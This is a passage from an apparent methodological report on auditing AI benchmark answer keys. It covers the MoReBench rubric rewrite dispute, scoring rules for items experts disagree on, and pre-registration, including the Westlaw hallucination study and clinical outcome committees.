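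The new labels raised the measured accuracy of four leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. Physicians had checked only a small fraction of those labels, so the new scores partly measure agreement with Gemini. Much of the increase is probably real, because the physicians often disagreed with the original labels, but its size is less certain than the audit's headline suggests.

Answer keys can also shape later models, so developers who train on a faulty key written by a model pass the key's mistakes on to the new model. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding one for matching the old labels and the other for matching the new ones. On the 50 physician-checked items, the copy trained on the old labels averaged 38.4% and the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9%. The advantage shrank to about one point on three related medical tests.

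### The dispute over MoReBench

When a model revises a rubric for moral reasoning, there is nothing like the published formula that a physician can use to check a medical score. This makes it harder to tell whether the model has corrected the rubric or made it easier to satisfy.

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. A response earns the weight by meeting a positive criterion or avoiding a negative one, and its score is the share of the total weight it earns. A model, GPT-oss-120b, checks whether the response meets each criterion.

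In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan research expedition must decide whether to continue when Alex, the strongest climber, shows signs of altitude sickness. A response earns 3 points for reaching a clear conclusion and loses 3 for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague, Maya. It also earns 3 for conceding that Maya appears to want to go on.

The experts were instructed to write criteria that were "highly specific" to the case and that most good responses would meet, whichever line of argument they followed. A second expert reviewed every rubric, applying the same requirement that most good responses meet the criteria.

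Models did poorly, especially at weighing one consideration against another. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) report in *MoReBench*, a summary published by Scale AI, that models met over 80% of the criteria about avoiding harm but fewer than half of those about logical reasoning. They conclude that current models are undertrained in moral deliberation.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, June 2026) argues that the rubrics are largely to blame. Zhu and Lazar had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against the generality rule and propose a rewrite for each one that failed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then accepted or replaced each rewrite. This changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%. When Zhu and Lazar rescored the same responses from 13 models, the mean score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

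For five of the models, they also report scores on the rewritten and unchanged criteria separately:

| Criteria | Three larger models | Two smaller models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewritten (5,043) | 58.5 → 96.3 | 54.1 → 94.4 |
| Unchanged (6,407) | 87.0 → 86.8 | 84.9 → 85.0 |

#### The case for the rewrite

The rewrite applied a requirement that the benchmark's makers had set themselves, and some of the original criteria seem to break it. For example, a thoughtful answer to the climbing dilemma could easily leave out what Maya appears to want. GPT-5.4 also screened every criterion without seeing any model's response, so it couldn't single out the criteria that models had failed.

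Every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points, and the two models that did the rewriting got no obvious advantage. GPT-5.4 gained 19.6 points and rose from ninth place to fifth, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 17.3 and fell from sixth to tenth.

Zhu and Lazar offer separate evidence that wording matters. They had models write their own rubrics, then matched 5,181 pairs of human and model criteria that made the same or nearly the same point. Responses met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model version 89.4%. In one case, a student wanted to keep a German shepherd in a dormitory. The human criterion required a response that "honestly assesses" whether the room is suitable and humane, while the model's criterion required only that the response consider the dog's welfare and whether the setting is suitable. One response failed the human criterion but passed the model's.

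The benchmark's own tests also give the critics some support. Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 dilemmas. These answers averaged 0.53, and a second set arguing for the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the experts earned just over half the available weight. The published formula also permits negative scores, and if the scale includes them, the experts earned about 77%. Either way, the experts' answers missed many points that most good answers were supposed to contain. Their length may explain part of this, since longer answers could cover more.

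#### The case against it

Different models may overlook the same considerations when answering, and may also judge them inessential when reviewing a rubric. Before the rewrite, the larger models scored 58.5 on the criteria that GPT-5.4 and Gemini later changed and 87.0 on the rest. That gap would appear whether the changed criteria were unfairly narrow or tested what models are bad at.

The stable scores on unchanged criteria show that the grader was consistent and that the gain came from the rewritten criteria. They don't help to choose between these explanations, because the scores could hardly have changed when the responses, the wording and the grader were all the same as before.

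Gains for every model are equally ambiguous, because an easier test would also produce them. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 to 7.6 points. Both of the smaller models passed 3,780 (83%) of the 4,581 rewritten criteria with positive weights, so those 3,780 criteria do little to separate strong answers from weak ones. But the original rubric wasn't very discriminating either, since it had already ranked one of the small models, Qwen 3.5 9B, fourth.

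The instructions to GPT-5.4 may have encouraged leniency. They included the rule that criteria should fit most good responses but left out the rule that criteria should be highly specific to the case. GPT-5.4 also wasn't asked to look for criteria that were too easy.

Some rewrites changed what a criterion tests. One original gave credit for noting that ignoring a therapist's advice could set a bad precedent. Its replacement requires the response to address the importance of the therapist's recommendation and to consider the user's reasons for hesitating. It drops the point about precedent and combines two requirements, although Zhu and Lazar criticize the human rubrics for combining requirements.

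Zhu and Lazar report no human check of the rewrites. They validated the generality test with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, which were also among the 13 models they scored. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, each rated the human rubrics less general than those of any of 14 models. But the three unanimously rejected only 23.8% of the human criteria, so a rule requiring all three to agree would probably have changed about half as many criteria.

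The same difficulty affects another of their findings, that model rubrics contain 2.26 times as many unique points as human ones. GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were unique, and its own rubrics had the highest ratio, 4.44. This may reflect length more than favoritism, since GPT-5.4 also wrote more criteria than any of the other ten models.

There is fairly good evidence that many of the original criteria were too narrow. But the evidence that the score of 89.3 measures moral reasoning better than 70.9 is weak, because nobody has shown that the new rubrics still penalize bad answers.

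#### A test that could decide

Chiu and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early December 2026, but they have the material for a good test. Their experts also wrote answers of deliberately low and medium quality for the same 30 dilemmas, and the original rubrics gave the three levels significantly different scores. The dilemmas come from the public set that Zhu and Lazar rewrote, so anyone with access to the answers could rescore them under the new criteria.

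If the old criteria were just too narrow, scores for the good answers should rise sharply while scores for the poor ones stay well below them. If the rewrite made the rubrics lenient, the poor answers' scores will rise about as much or more. Scores of 90 for good answers and 85 for poor ones would mean that the new rubrics barely distinguish between them.

Philosophers who took no part in either project could check the criteria directly. They would first list the points they expect in a good answer, then see the original and rewritten versions of each criterion, unlabeled and in random order. They would judge whether most good answers would meet each version and whether both versions test the same point. With a random sample of 200 rewritten criteria, they could estimate the share of sound rewrites to within about seven percentage points. They should also review some unchanged criteria, because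 GPT-5.4 may have approved bad ones that models happen to satisfy.

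## Scoring items on which experts still disagree

Even a careful blind review will leave some items unresolved, because qualified people can read the same sources, hear each other's reasons and still disagree. The benchmark team then has to decide how to score those items, and the choice can change a model's score by many points.

Some open items need repair instead of a scoring rule. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where an instruction gives too little context, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. The team can repair an ambiguous item, such as the earlier one about a father reading his daughter's messages, by adding the missing fact. No extra fact will settle what counts as a "reasonable time" to report a defect, so that item needs a scoring rule.

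### Five ways to count an open item

Suppose a benchmark has 200 yes-or-no questions. The panel settles 150 of them, and the model gets 129 of those right (86%). The five experts split three to two on each of the other 50, and the model's answer matches the majority's on 30.

| Treatment of the 50 open items | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop them | 129 / 150 | 86.0% |
| Use the majority's answer | (129 + 30) / 200 | 79.5% |
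| Accept any answer that an expert gave | (129 + 50) / 200 | 89.5% |
| Give credit equal to the share of experts who agree | (129 + 30 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.4) / 200 | 77.5% |
| Report them separately | 129 / 150 and 30 / 50 | 86.0% on settled items, 60.0% match with the majority on open ones |

Dropping items on which experts still disagree favors models that do worse on contested questions than on clear ones. It also means the score no longer covers the questions on which a user might most want advice.

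Using the majority's answer favors models that repeat the prevailing view. It treats two of the five experts as mistaken on every open item, although nobody has shown that they are.

Accepting any answer that an expert gave raises every model's score. When items have only two possible answers, even a model that guesses at random gets full credit on all 50, so the scores don't show differences between models. The method works better when an item has many options and the experts have ruled out most of them.

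Under proportional credit, no model can score above 90%, because even the majority's answer earns only 0.6 on a disputed item. A model still does best by choosing the majority's answer, so the rule doesn't reward it for recognizing that experts disagree. To reward that, the team has to ask the model for a probability. If three of five experts say "yes", a model that puts 60% on "yes" has a squared error of 0, and one that puts 100% on it has an error of 0.4² = 0.16. This scoring favors models that predict the spread of expert opinion well, but it penalizes a model that confidently gives the better answer when many experts have missed something.

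Separate reporting favors nobody, but readers who want a single number may quote whichever figure suits them. The team can discourage this by publishing the lowest and highest scores that any resolution of the open items could produce. If *c* is the number of settled items the model got right, *u* the number of open items and *N* the total, then:

lowest score = *c* / *N* = 129 / 200 = 64.5%

highest score = (*c* + *u*) / *N* = 179 / 200 = 89.5%

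The range is 25 points wide because experts still disagree on a quarter of the items. It doesn't include the added uncertainty from which questions happened to be chosen for the test.

### Whether a lead depends on the open items

How the team scores open items can also change which of two models ranks first. Suppose a second model gets 123 of the settled items right and matches the majority's answer on 45 of the open ones. It trails the first model by four points if the team drops the open items (82% against 86%) but leads by 4.5 points if the team counts the majority's answer as correct (84% against 79.5%).

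Comparing the two models' ranges overstates the uncertainty about the gap between them. The second model's range is 61.5% to 86.5%, so the ranges alone seem to allow anything from a 28-point lead for the first model to a 22-point lead for the second. But an open item can't affect the gap if both models gave the same answer. If they differ on only 15 open items, the first model's six-item lead could grow to 21 items or become a nine-item deficit, so the true gap is between a 10.5-point lead and a 4.5-point deficit.

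If one model's lead on the settled items is larger than the number of open items on which the two models differ, that model stays ahead no matter how the team scores the open items. Otherwise, the team can't say which model is better without justifying how it scores them.

### Precedent labels that lawyers find hard to separate

Before relying on an old case, a US lawyer checks whether later courts have weakened it. Commercial services attach labels such as "overruled", "distinguished", "criticized" or "questioned" to each later decision that cites the case. Lawyers may struggle to tell whether a court criticized the case or merely questioned it, and the practical difference can be small.

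In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested four models on 239 such citations, using expert labels from a 2018 study by Paul Hellyer. To handle disagreement, they left out citations Hellyer had marked as ambiguous and accepted more than one label for 46 of the remaining citations (19%). They also scored the models twice, once with the detailed labels and once with five broad groups, one of which was "criticized or questioned".

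GPT-5-mini scored highest on the detailed labels, at 67.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the broad groups, at 79.1%. With the detailed labels, GPT-5-mini correctly labeled only 4 of 36 "criticized" citations and none of the 9 "questioned" ones.

Broad groups also make guessing easier. The group "limited or distinguished" was an acceptable answer for 156 of the 239 citations, so a program that always chose it would score 65%. On the detailed labels, always choosing "distinguished" would score about 55%. The best models beat these constant answers by 14 points on the broad groups and 12 on the detailed labels, so most of the increase in score on broad groups may reflect an easier test.

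Removing the ambiguous citations didn't remove every defensible disagreement. In one case, a bankruptcy court declined to follow *In re Matthews* because its rule led to "unintended and inequitable results". The label was "not followed", which belongs to the "limited or distinguished" group, but a model answered "criticized or questioned". Demir and Canbaz consider both answers defensible, but they scored the model's as an error.

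They therefore also measured how serious each error was. They ranked the groups from 1 for a neutral citation to 5 for an invalidated precedent and averaged the distance between answer and label. The *Matthews* answer is one step off, while calling an overruled case neutral is four steps off. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average error on the broad groups, at 0.39 steps.

This measure penalizes defensible disagreements less, but its scale is another judgment that lawyers could dispute. It also penalizes overstating a precedent's weakness as much as understating it, although a lawyer who cites an overruled case in court will probably face worse consequences than one who needlessly avoids a sound case.

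### Asking experts for every defensible answer

A forced choice between "yes" and "no" hides what an expert thinks when both answers seem reasonable. Suppose 100 lawyers consider whether a contract term is unfair. Forty think only "yes" is defensible, 20 think only "no" is, and 40 think both are. If the last 40 choose at random, "yes" wins 60 to 40. If they all give the contract the benefit of the doubt, "no" wins 60 to 40, even though the lawyers' views are the same.

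Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in choosing models to replace human graders, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They recommend asking people to mark every answer they consider reasonable (a "response set"). The usual method makes people pick a single answer, then chooses the model that best matches their picks. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine models, the usual method selected graders that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

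An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describes how people's views turn into votes:

*O* = *F* × (*E* × *θ*)

Here *θ* lists the share of people who would settle on each response set after careful thought. In the contract example, the shares are 40% for "yes" only, 20% for "no" only and 40% for both. *E* is a table of how often people make careless mistakes, *F* is a table of how they choose one answer when they accept several, and *O* is the resulting split of votes. Many combinations of *θ* and *F* produce the same votes, so counting forced choices more carefully can't recover what people thought.

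A case study using online comments shows how much this can matter. People had to pick a single toxicity rating for each comment, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They checked how often each of five models made the same decision as people about which comments to block. When they assumed 20% or less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best grader. At 30%, the best was Mistral Small, whose decisions matched people's 84% of the time. Sonnet still ranked first on ordinary agreement, but its decisions matched people's only 55% of the time. The original ratings couldn't show which assumption was right.

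A panel can avoid this problem by offering "both are defensible" as an answer. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with this option identified good graders just as well as three ratings per item without it.

Response sets also give the team a better rule for accepting several answers. It can accept any answer that at least a chosen share of experts consider defensible. In the contract example, 80 lawyers accept "yes" and 60 accept "no", so a 50% threshold admits both answers and a 70% threshold admits only "yes". The threshold is still a policy choice, but it stops one eccentric expert from making an answer acceptable. If the original panel could not mark more than one answer as defensible, labelers who stand by their reasons on a second reading, as some did in the study of withdrawn labels described earlier, provide similar evidence.

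### Allowing for doubt about the majority

A three-to-two split among five experts is weak evidence of what most experts think, because another five might have split the other way. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues include this uncertainty in the score in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023). They used photographs of skin conditions for which dermatologists had ranked the likely diagnoses from 419 possibilities.

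For each case, Stutz and colleagues assign a probability to every possible diagnosis and call these probabilities plausibilities. The dermatologists' answers don't fix the plausibilities exactly, so a statistical model generates many sets of values that are consistent with the answers. Each set has one diagnosis with the highest plausibility. Two definitions follow:

certainty of an answer = share of the generated sets in which that answer ranks first

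uncertainty-adjusted accuracy = average certainty of the model's answers across all items

If the model may name three candidates, its score on an item is the sum of their certainties. Ordinary accuracy is the special case in which one answer has a certainty of 1 on every item.

For a yes-or-no legal question, the calculation is short. Before anyone votes, treat every possible split of opinion in the profession as equally likely. After a three-to-two vote for "yes", the probability that most of the profession favors "yes" is 42/64, or about 66%. It is 89% after a four-to-one vote and 98% after a unanimous one. If the 150 settled items in the earlier example count as certain, the model's adjusted accuracy is:

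(129 + 30 × 0.656 + 20 × 0.344) / 200 = 77.8%

One of the skin cases shows why a single label can mislead. Six dermatologists mostly hesitated between hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. If a diagnosis gets one point for each first place, half a point for each second and a third of a point for each third, hemangioma leads melanoma by 3.5 to 3.33. Model A listed hemangioma among its three candidates but left out melanoma, while model B listed both. Both models get full credit when scored against hemangioma alone, but uncertainty-adjusted scoring gives model A 0.70 and model B 1.

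In at least a quarter of the dataset's cases, the certainty of the leading diagnosis was well below 1. Accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favorable sets of plausibilities. Scores against a single label were typically too high and did not show this variation.

The adjusted score depends on assumptions that the data don't settle. A second statistical model gave model A only 0.52 on the same skin case. The analyst also has to choose how far to trust the dermatologists, and more trust produces higher certainty. Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of trust levels instead of choosing one.

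The method mainly handles uncertainty about which answer the majority favors, which a bigger panel can reduce. If 500 lawyers split 300 to 200, the majority's answer has a certainty of almost 1 and the model's score returns to 79.5%, even though 40% of the profession still disagrees. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When they also required a model's top two or three diagnoses to match the top two or three in the plausibilities, scores fell sharply and the ranking of the models changed.

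### Choosing whose judgments count

A majority also depends on who is on the panel. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) make the choice of panel explicit in *Jury Learning*, a method for building classifiers for disputed questions such as whether a comment is toxic. The system predicts how each labeler would judge an item, rather than predicting a single label. The user then chooses which groups sit on the jury and in what proportions. The system draws jurors from those groups, combines their predicted judgments, and repeats the draw so that the result doesn't depend on a few individuals. When practitioners designed their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

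The makeup of a jury can change the majority label on a legal item. Suppose 80% of lawyers who represent tenants consider a lease term unfair, but only 30% of those who represent landlords do. On average, 55% of a jury with six of each would vote "unfair". With three tenants' lawyers and nine landlords' lawyers, that share would fall to 42.5%, which is no longer a majority.

A benchmark team can use this idea without predicting jurors' answers, by recording each expert's relevant background and recalculating the score with different weights for each group. A small change in the score means the composition of the panel matters little. If the change is large, the team should name the group whose judgment the main score represents. Real answers are preferable to predicted ones here because a model that predicts jurors badly would add its own errors to the answer key, and the people it is meant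 to represent would have had no say.

### What low agreement means

In the 200-item example, the model matches the majority on 60% of the 50 open items. If the profession is split 60 to 40 on each of these items, a randomly chosen expert will also match the profession's majority only 60% of the time. Guessing by coin flip would match 50% on average, and would do at least as well as the model about one time in ten. The result therefore can't show whether the model reasons like an expert or guesses. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the more general point that high accuracy is almost impossible unless the right answers are fairly certain, and that when they are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than a random labeler.

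The useful comparison is between the model and an individual expert on the same items. An expert on the panel has an unfair advantage when scored against the panel's majority, because their own vote helped create it. A leave-one-out comparison avoids this by removing one expert at a time and scoring both that expert and the model against the remaining experts.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses this design with three dermatologists. The comparison was possible for only 78 of 318 suitable cases, partly because of how the public dataset stored the diagnoses. Those 78 were more contested than the rest, with more diagnoses per case and less confident dermatologists, so agreement on them probably understates agreement on ordinary cases.

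#### Annotators who split on judicial philosophy

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares models with individual annotators instead of a single answer key. Three people with legal training read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether the reasoning followed a law's text or its purpose. They could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". On average, two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time (kappa 0.474). Zheng and colleagues kept all the answers because they considered the task partly subjective.

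Models matched an annotator only 48% of the time on whether an opinion favored formal or substantive equality, but annotators matched each other just 51% of the time. On the five questions where annotators agreed most, the figures were 75% to 79% for models and 76% to 81% for annotators. Models also chose "Hard to Say" more often where the annotators split. The models' low scores on some questions are therefore weak evidence that they understand judicial philosophy worse than these annotators do.

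Inexperience may be one reason the three annotators disagreed. One had an undergraduate degree in legal studies, and the other two were still law students. A model that matches them isn't necessarily as good as a judge.

Zheng and colleagues also tried two rules for combining the answers. The first records the majority answer, or "Hard to Say" if all three annotators differ. The second records "Hard to Say" unless all three agree. Given the average agreement, the annotators must have been unanimous on between 54% and 69% of the questions, so the second rule assigns "Hard to Say" to the other 31% to 46%, as well as to any questions on which all three chose it. That rule favors cautious models. It also gives the same label to two different findings, because an annotator who answers "Hard to Say" means that the opinion shows no clear tendency, while two annotators who pick opposite sides each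 think it shows one.

#### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, another task without an independent answer key. A model read two proposals and said which was better. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs. The paper estimates that another researcher would match them on 77%.

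To build the benchmark, four experienced researchers scored each group of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Agreement between researchers from different pairs was 53% before the discussions and 68% afterward among preferences held with strong confidence. Since those researchers hadn't talked to each other, they can't have agreed just by giving in to a colleague, though the confidence filter accounts for an unknown part of the increase. The final benchmark includes only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which raised agreement to 77%, so the result provides little evidence about closer choices.

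The human figure comes from a slightly different task. Baig and colleagues often lacked a second researcher who had scored both proposals in a pair, so they compared scores drawn at random from two researchers. One researcher may grade more harshly than the other, which adds noise. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The model saw both proposals together, so the gap between it and a researcher doing the same task may be larger than 17 points.

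Models can also exceed the 77% agreement rate between researchers. If each researcher takes the prevailing view on 87% of pairs and departs from it independently of the others, two researchers will agree on about 77% of pairs (0.87² + 0.13²). A model that always gave the prevailing view would agree with a single researcher on 87%.

Fable 5's result is below the human estimate even after allowing for a margin of error of about 10 points either way. But it is barely distinguishable from guessing, which would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs. Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near 50%, even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

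A model may score low because it applies a different standard from the researchers', not because it is guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence of this in pairs of proposals that answered the same research question, where models seemed to put too much weight on how directly a proposal addressed the question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it matched the researchers on only about 4 of the other 18. Reading the models' reasons on such pairs would help show whether they use a worse standard or a defensible one that the researchers don't share. Measuring the overall score to within five points would take about 370 pairs.

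## Fixing the rules in advance and publishing corrections

A review team often decides how to count tied or unanswerable items after it knows how each option would affect the score. Pre-registration prevents this by having the team publish a dated plan for the review and analysis before anyone sees the results. If labels later change, a public record of the changes lets readers check how each one affected the scores.

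### How late choices raise a score

Suppose a panel has reviewed a legal benchmark of 500 items. It settled 440 of them, and the model got 365 of those right. The team still has to decide how to count the other 60:

- The panel tied on 20 items. The model is right on 8 if the original labels stand, and on 13 if a senior lawyer breaks the ties.
- Another 15 items have two defensible answers. The model gave the majority's answer on 6, but it gets credit for all 15 if either answer counts.
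- The last 25 items leave out a fact that the answer depends on. The model matches the original label on 10. The team can keep these items or drop them.

| Tied items | Items with two defensible answers | Keep the 25 incomplete items | Drop them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original label stands | Majority's answer only | 77.8% | 79.8% |
| Senior lawyer decides | Majority's answer only | 78.8% | 80.8% |
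| Original label stands | Either answer | 79.6% | 81.7% |
| Senior lawyer decides | Either answer | 80.6% | 82.7% |

A reasonable person could defend any of these eight scores, which average 80.2%. A team that tries several rules and keeps the one with the highest score will report 82.7%. This can happen without dishonesty, because the case for dropping an incomplete question is easier to notice when the team's own model has just failed it.

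Picking the best result from several scoring rules inflates a model's score even if none of the rules favors the model. If five rules give scores that vary independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of one point, the highest will typically be about 1.2 points above that average. Real rules are applied to mostly the same items, so their scores are correlated and the inflation is usually smaller. A team that didn't register a plan can still publish the score under every rule instead of only the best one.

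### A plan for 500 items

The plan below is for a hypothetical benchmark of 500 yes-or-no questions about Kansas housing law. Three models will take the test. The team registers the plan before running the models, because even a list of disputed items would show which model is ahead.

| Decision | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Authority | Kansas statutes and binding court rulings in force on January 1, 2027. Each item asks what the law requires, not how a judge would probably rule. |
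| Items to review | Every item on which at least one model differs from the label. |
| Agreed items | A random sample of 150 items on which all three models match the label. |
| Adjudicators | Three Kansas housing lawyers, including one who mostly represents landlords and one who mostly represents tenants. None wrote the labels or has worked for a developer of the models. The team publishes their fees and other interests. |
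| Blinding | Lawyers lock in their own answers first. They then see two candidate answers in random order, without sources. |
| Ties | Two matching final answers settle an item. Otherwise it stays open. |
| Open items | They stay in the test. They earn no credit in the main score and full credit in a second score. |
| Main score | The estimated share of all 500 items on which the panel settled on the model's answer, with a 95% confidence interval. |
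| Stopping point | The review ends when all three lawyers have answered every selected item once in each round. The team calculates scores only after freezing the labels. |

The team expects about 140 disputed items. If 5% of the 360 agreed items are wrong, a sample of 150 of them gives each model's score a standard error of about 1.3 points, or 1.0 after the usual correction for sampling a large share of the items. Each lawyer would read about 290 items. At six minutes each, the pace of the dementia panel described earlier, the first reading would take each lawyer 29 hours. Legal questions may well take longer, so the team should time a few practice items from outside the test before committing to the plan.

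The plan should state when adjudication ends, which is easy to overlook. If the team can bring in another lawyer whenever its preferred model comes second, that model gets extra chances to win. The plan should also name the exact version of each model and of the scoring program.

### A registered test and a dispute with a vendor

Companies have advertised their AI legal research tools as avoiding "hallucinations", or made-up information. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, which they describe as the first pre-registered evaluation of such tools. They registered 202 questions on March 22, 2024, which kept them from choosing questions the tools had already failed.

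People with legal expertise graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Another grader, working only from the written criteria, regraded a random sample of 48 answers without seeing the first grades. The new grades matched the first ones for 85.4% of the sample (kappa 0.77).

Magesh and colleagues also disclose in their 2024 preprint that they had run one of the questions before registering it. They reworded some questions to get a more factual answer, which the plan allowed, and marked those questions in the data.

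The study was disputed even though it had been registered. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the study tested another of the company's products, Ask Practical Law AI. In a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company objected that this product wasn't meant for researching primary law. It also wanted researchers to set benchmarks and definitions with the industry. It then gave the team access to the Westlaw tool.

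The team put the registered questions to that tool in May 2024. It answered 42% of them accurately and hallucinated on about a third, nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. Thomson Reuters replied that the tool was about 90% accurate in its own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements. The company suggested that the study included types of questions that its customers rarely or never ask.

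Unusual questions could explain the whole gap only if they made up much of the test. If the tool answered 90% of ordinary questions accurately and no unusual ones, unusual questions would have to make up 53% of the test to bring accuracy down to 42%, and more if the tool got some of them right. The oddest questions in the study rested on a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian was guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels. There were only 22 of these, and accuracy was highest on them.

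The two sides may also have measured different things. Magesh and colleagues did not count a refusal or an answer without citations as accurate, and they classed a whole answer as a hallucination if it contained a single false statement. Longer answers have more chances to contain a false statement, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for its main competitor, Lexis+ AI. If Thomson Reuters counts any answer without an error as accurate, the comparable figure from the study is about 67%. Unusual questions would then need to make up only about a quarter of the test to explain the gap.

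Mike Dahn, who heads product management for Westlaw, argued that "errors" would be a better term than "hallucinations" because people often use "hallucinations" to mean only fabrications (Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*).

Magesh and colleagues answer that they were testing whether the tools had eliminated hallucinations, not how often customers encounter them. Only the vendors know what customers ask. Their answer is a good reply to the advertising, but it means nobody should quote the one-third figure as Westlaw's everyday error rate.

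A vendor can still reject the definitions in a registered plan. A benchmark team can ask vendors to comment before the test and publish their comments with the plan, but it has good reason not to give them a veto. Magesh and colleagues point out that vendor-driven audits of facial recognition and hiring software failed to identify serious problems.

### Outcome committees in clinical trials

In a large drug trial, doctors at many hospitals report events such as heart attacks. An outcome committee often reviews the records, without knowing which treatment each patient received, and decides which events count. A charter sets the committee's rules in advance, including how it defines each event, which records its members see, and how they resolve disagreements.

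These committees seem to make little difference to the comparison between treatments. In *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment on treatment effect estimates*, Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues (2016) reviewed 47 trials with about 275,000 patients. They compared the treatment effect based on the committees' assessments with the effect based on the hospital doctors' assessments, and the average ratio was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04). In most of the trials, though, the doctors didn't know who had received which treatment either, so there was little bias for a committee to remove.

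A committee can still change the totals a great deal. In the PURSUIT trial of the heart drug eptifibatide, published in 1998, the committee found that 15.7% of patients on placebo and 14.2% of those on the drug had died or had a heart attack within 30 days. The hospital doctors had counted about 10% and 8%. The committee's totals were more than 50% higher, but the gap between the groups changed much less, from about 2 percentage points to 1.5.

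A blinded review of a benchmark might similarly change every model's score more than it changes the gaps between them. But the trials give little reason to trust a single model's score. A patient's treatment doesn't affect what counts as a heart attack, but a model's own answer to a disputed item is a candidate for the new label.

### Defects that nobody foresaw

Dated amendments are a workable compromise between a review plan that forbids all changes and one that allows any. Teams can't foresee every defect, such as a tax program that skips a required zero on line 22 of a form, so forbidding all changes would force them to keep labels they know are wrong. Allowing any change would give back the freedom that registration was meant to remove.

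*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how rules fixed in advance can work. The study compared ways of scoring AI customer service agents on τ²-bench, the benchmark with the ambiguous airline policy. Two people labeled 120 conversations on three questions: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the customer's records or leave them alone. They froze their guidelines after one practice conversation, then worked separately without seeing the automatic scores or the benchmark's own answers.

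The two labelers agreed on whether the agent followed the policy only 65.0% of the time. The procedure already allowed them one meeting to clarify the rule and one fresh round of labeling if agreement was low. They decided that an agent complied if the final outcome did, even if it had corrected a mistake along the way. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell slightly, from 0.317 to 0.306, because both labelers had begun answering "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%.

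Im had also chosen a second measure in advance, Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently. It rose from 0.315 to 0.595. Someone who picked a measure after seeing the results could have presented the same amendment as a success or a failure.

The two added another amendment while settling their remaining disagreements. If a customer has fully confirmed a change, the agent must carry it out even if the customer then ends the conversation. They applied this rule to all seven conversations it covered and recorded a reason for each. This amendment deserves more scrutiny than the first because they wrote it while deciding the cases it affected.

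The two labelers settled 80 of the 360 labels by discussion. Im kept both labelers' original files and repeated the analysis using only the labels they had agreed on independently. With all the labels, a simple rule-based check matched the human verdicts on request handling 18.2 percentage points more often than an AI judge did. With only the independently agreed labels, its lead was 18.6 points. On policy compliance, the ranking of the scoring methods changed, so Im makes no claim about which is best.

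This repeat analysis shows that most of the conclusions don't depend on the 80 negotiated labels, but it doesn't show that those labels are right. Im was also one of the two labelers, and the other was a colleague at the same company.

The study also shows how to handle a fault found after the results are in. Im tested safety checks meant to stop agents from making forbidden changes. In two conversations that Im traced, the checks had read shortened records and so rejected valid requests. Im reported the planned results with the fault in place and explained it separately. Repairing the checks and rerunning the experiment would have been defensible, but it would also have given the checks another chance to produce a good result.

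An amendment to the rules is most credible if the team dates it and gives a reason before calculating its effect on any score. The team should apply it throughout the test and report results with and without it. If the team already knows how a change affects the scores, it should call the new result exploratory. For example, Li and colleagues' study of AI judges lists three analyses specified in advance and labels the later ones exploratory.

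A plan can also require testing the corrections, for example with deliberately poor answers, as suggested earlier for MoReBench's rewritten criteria.

### Publishing a correction

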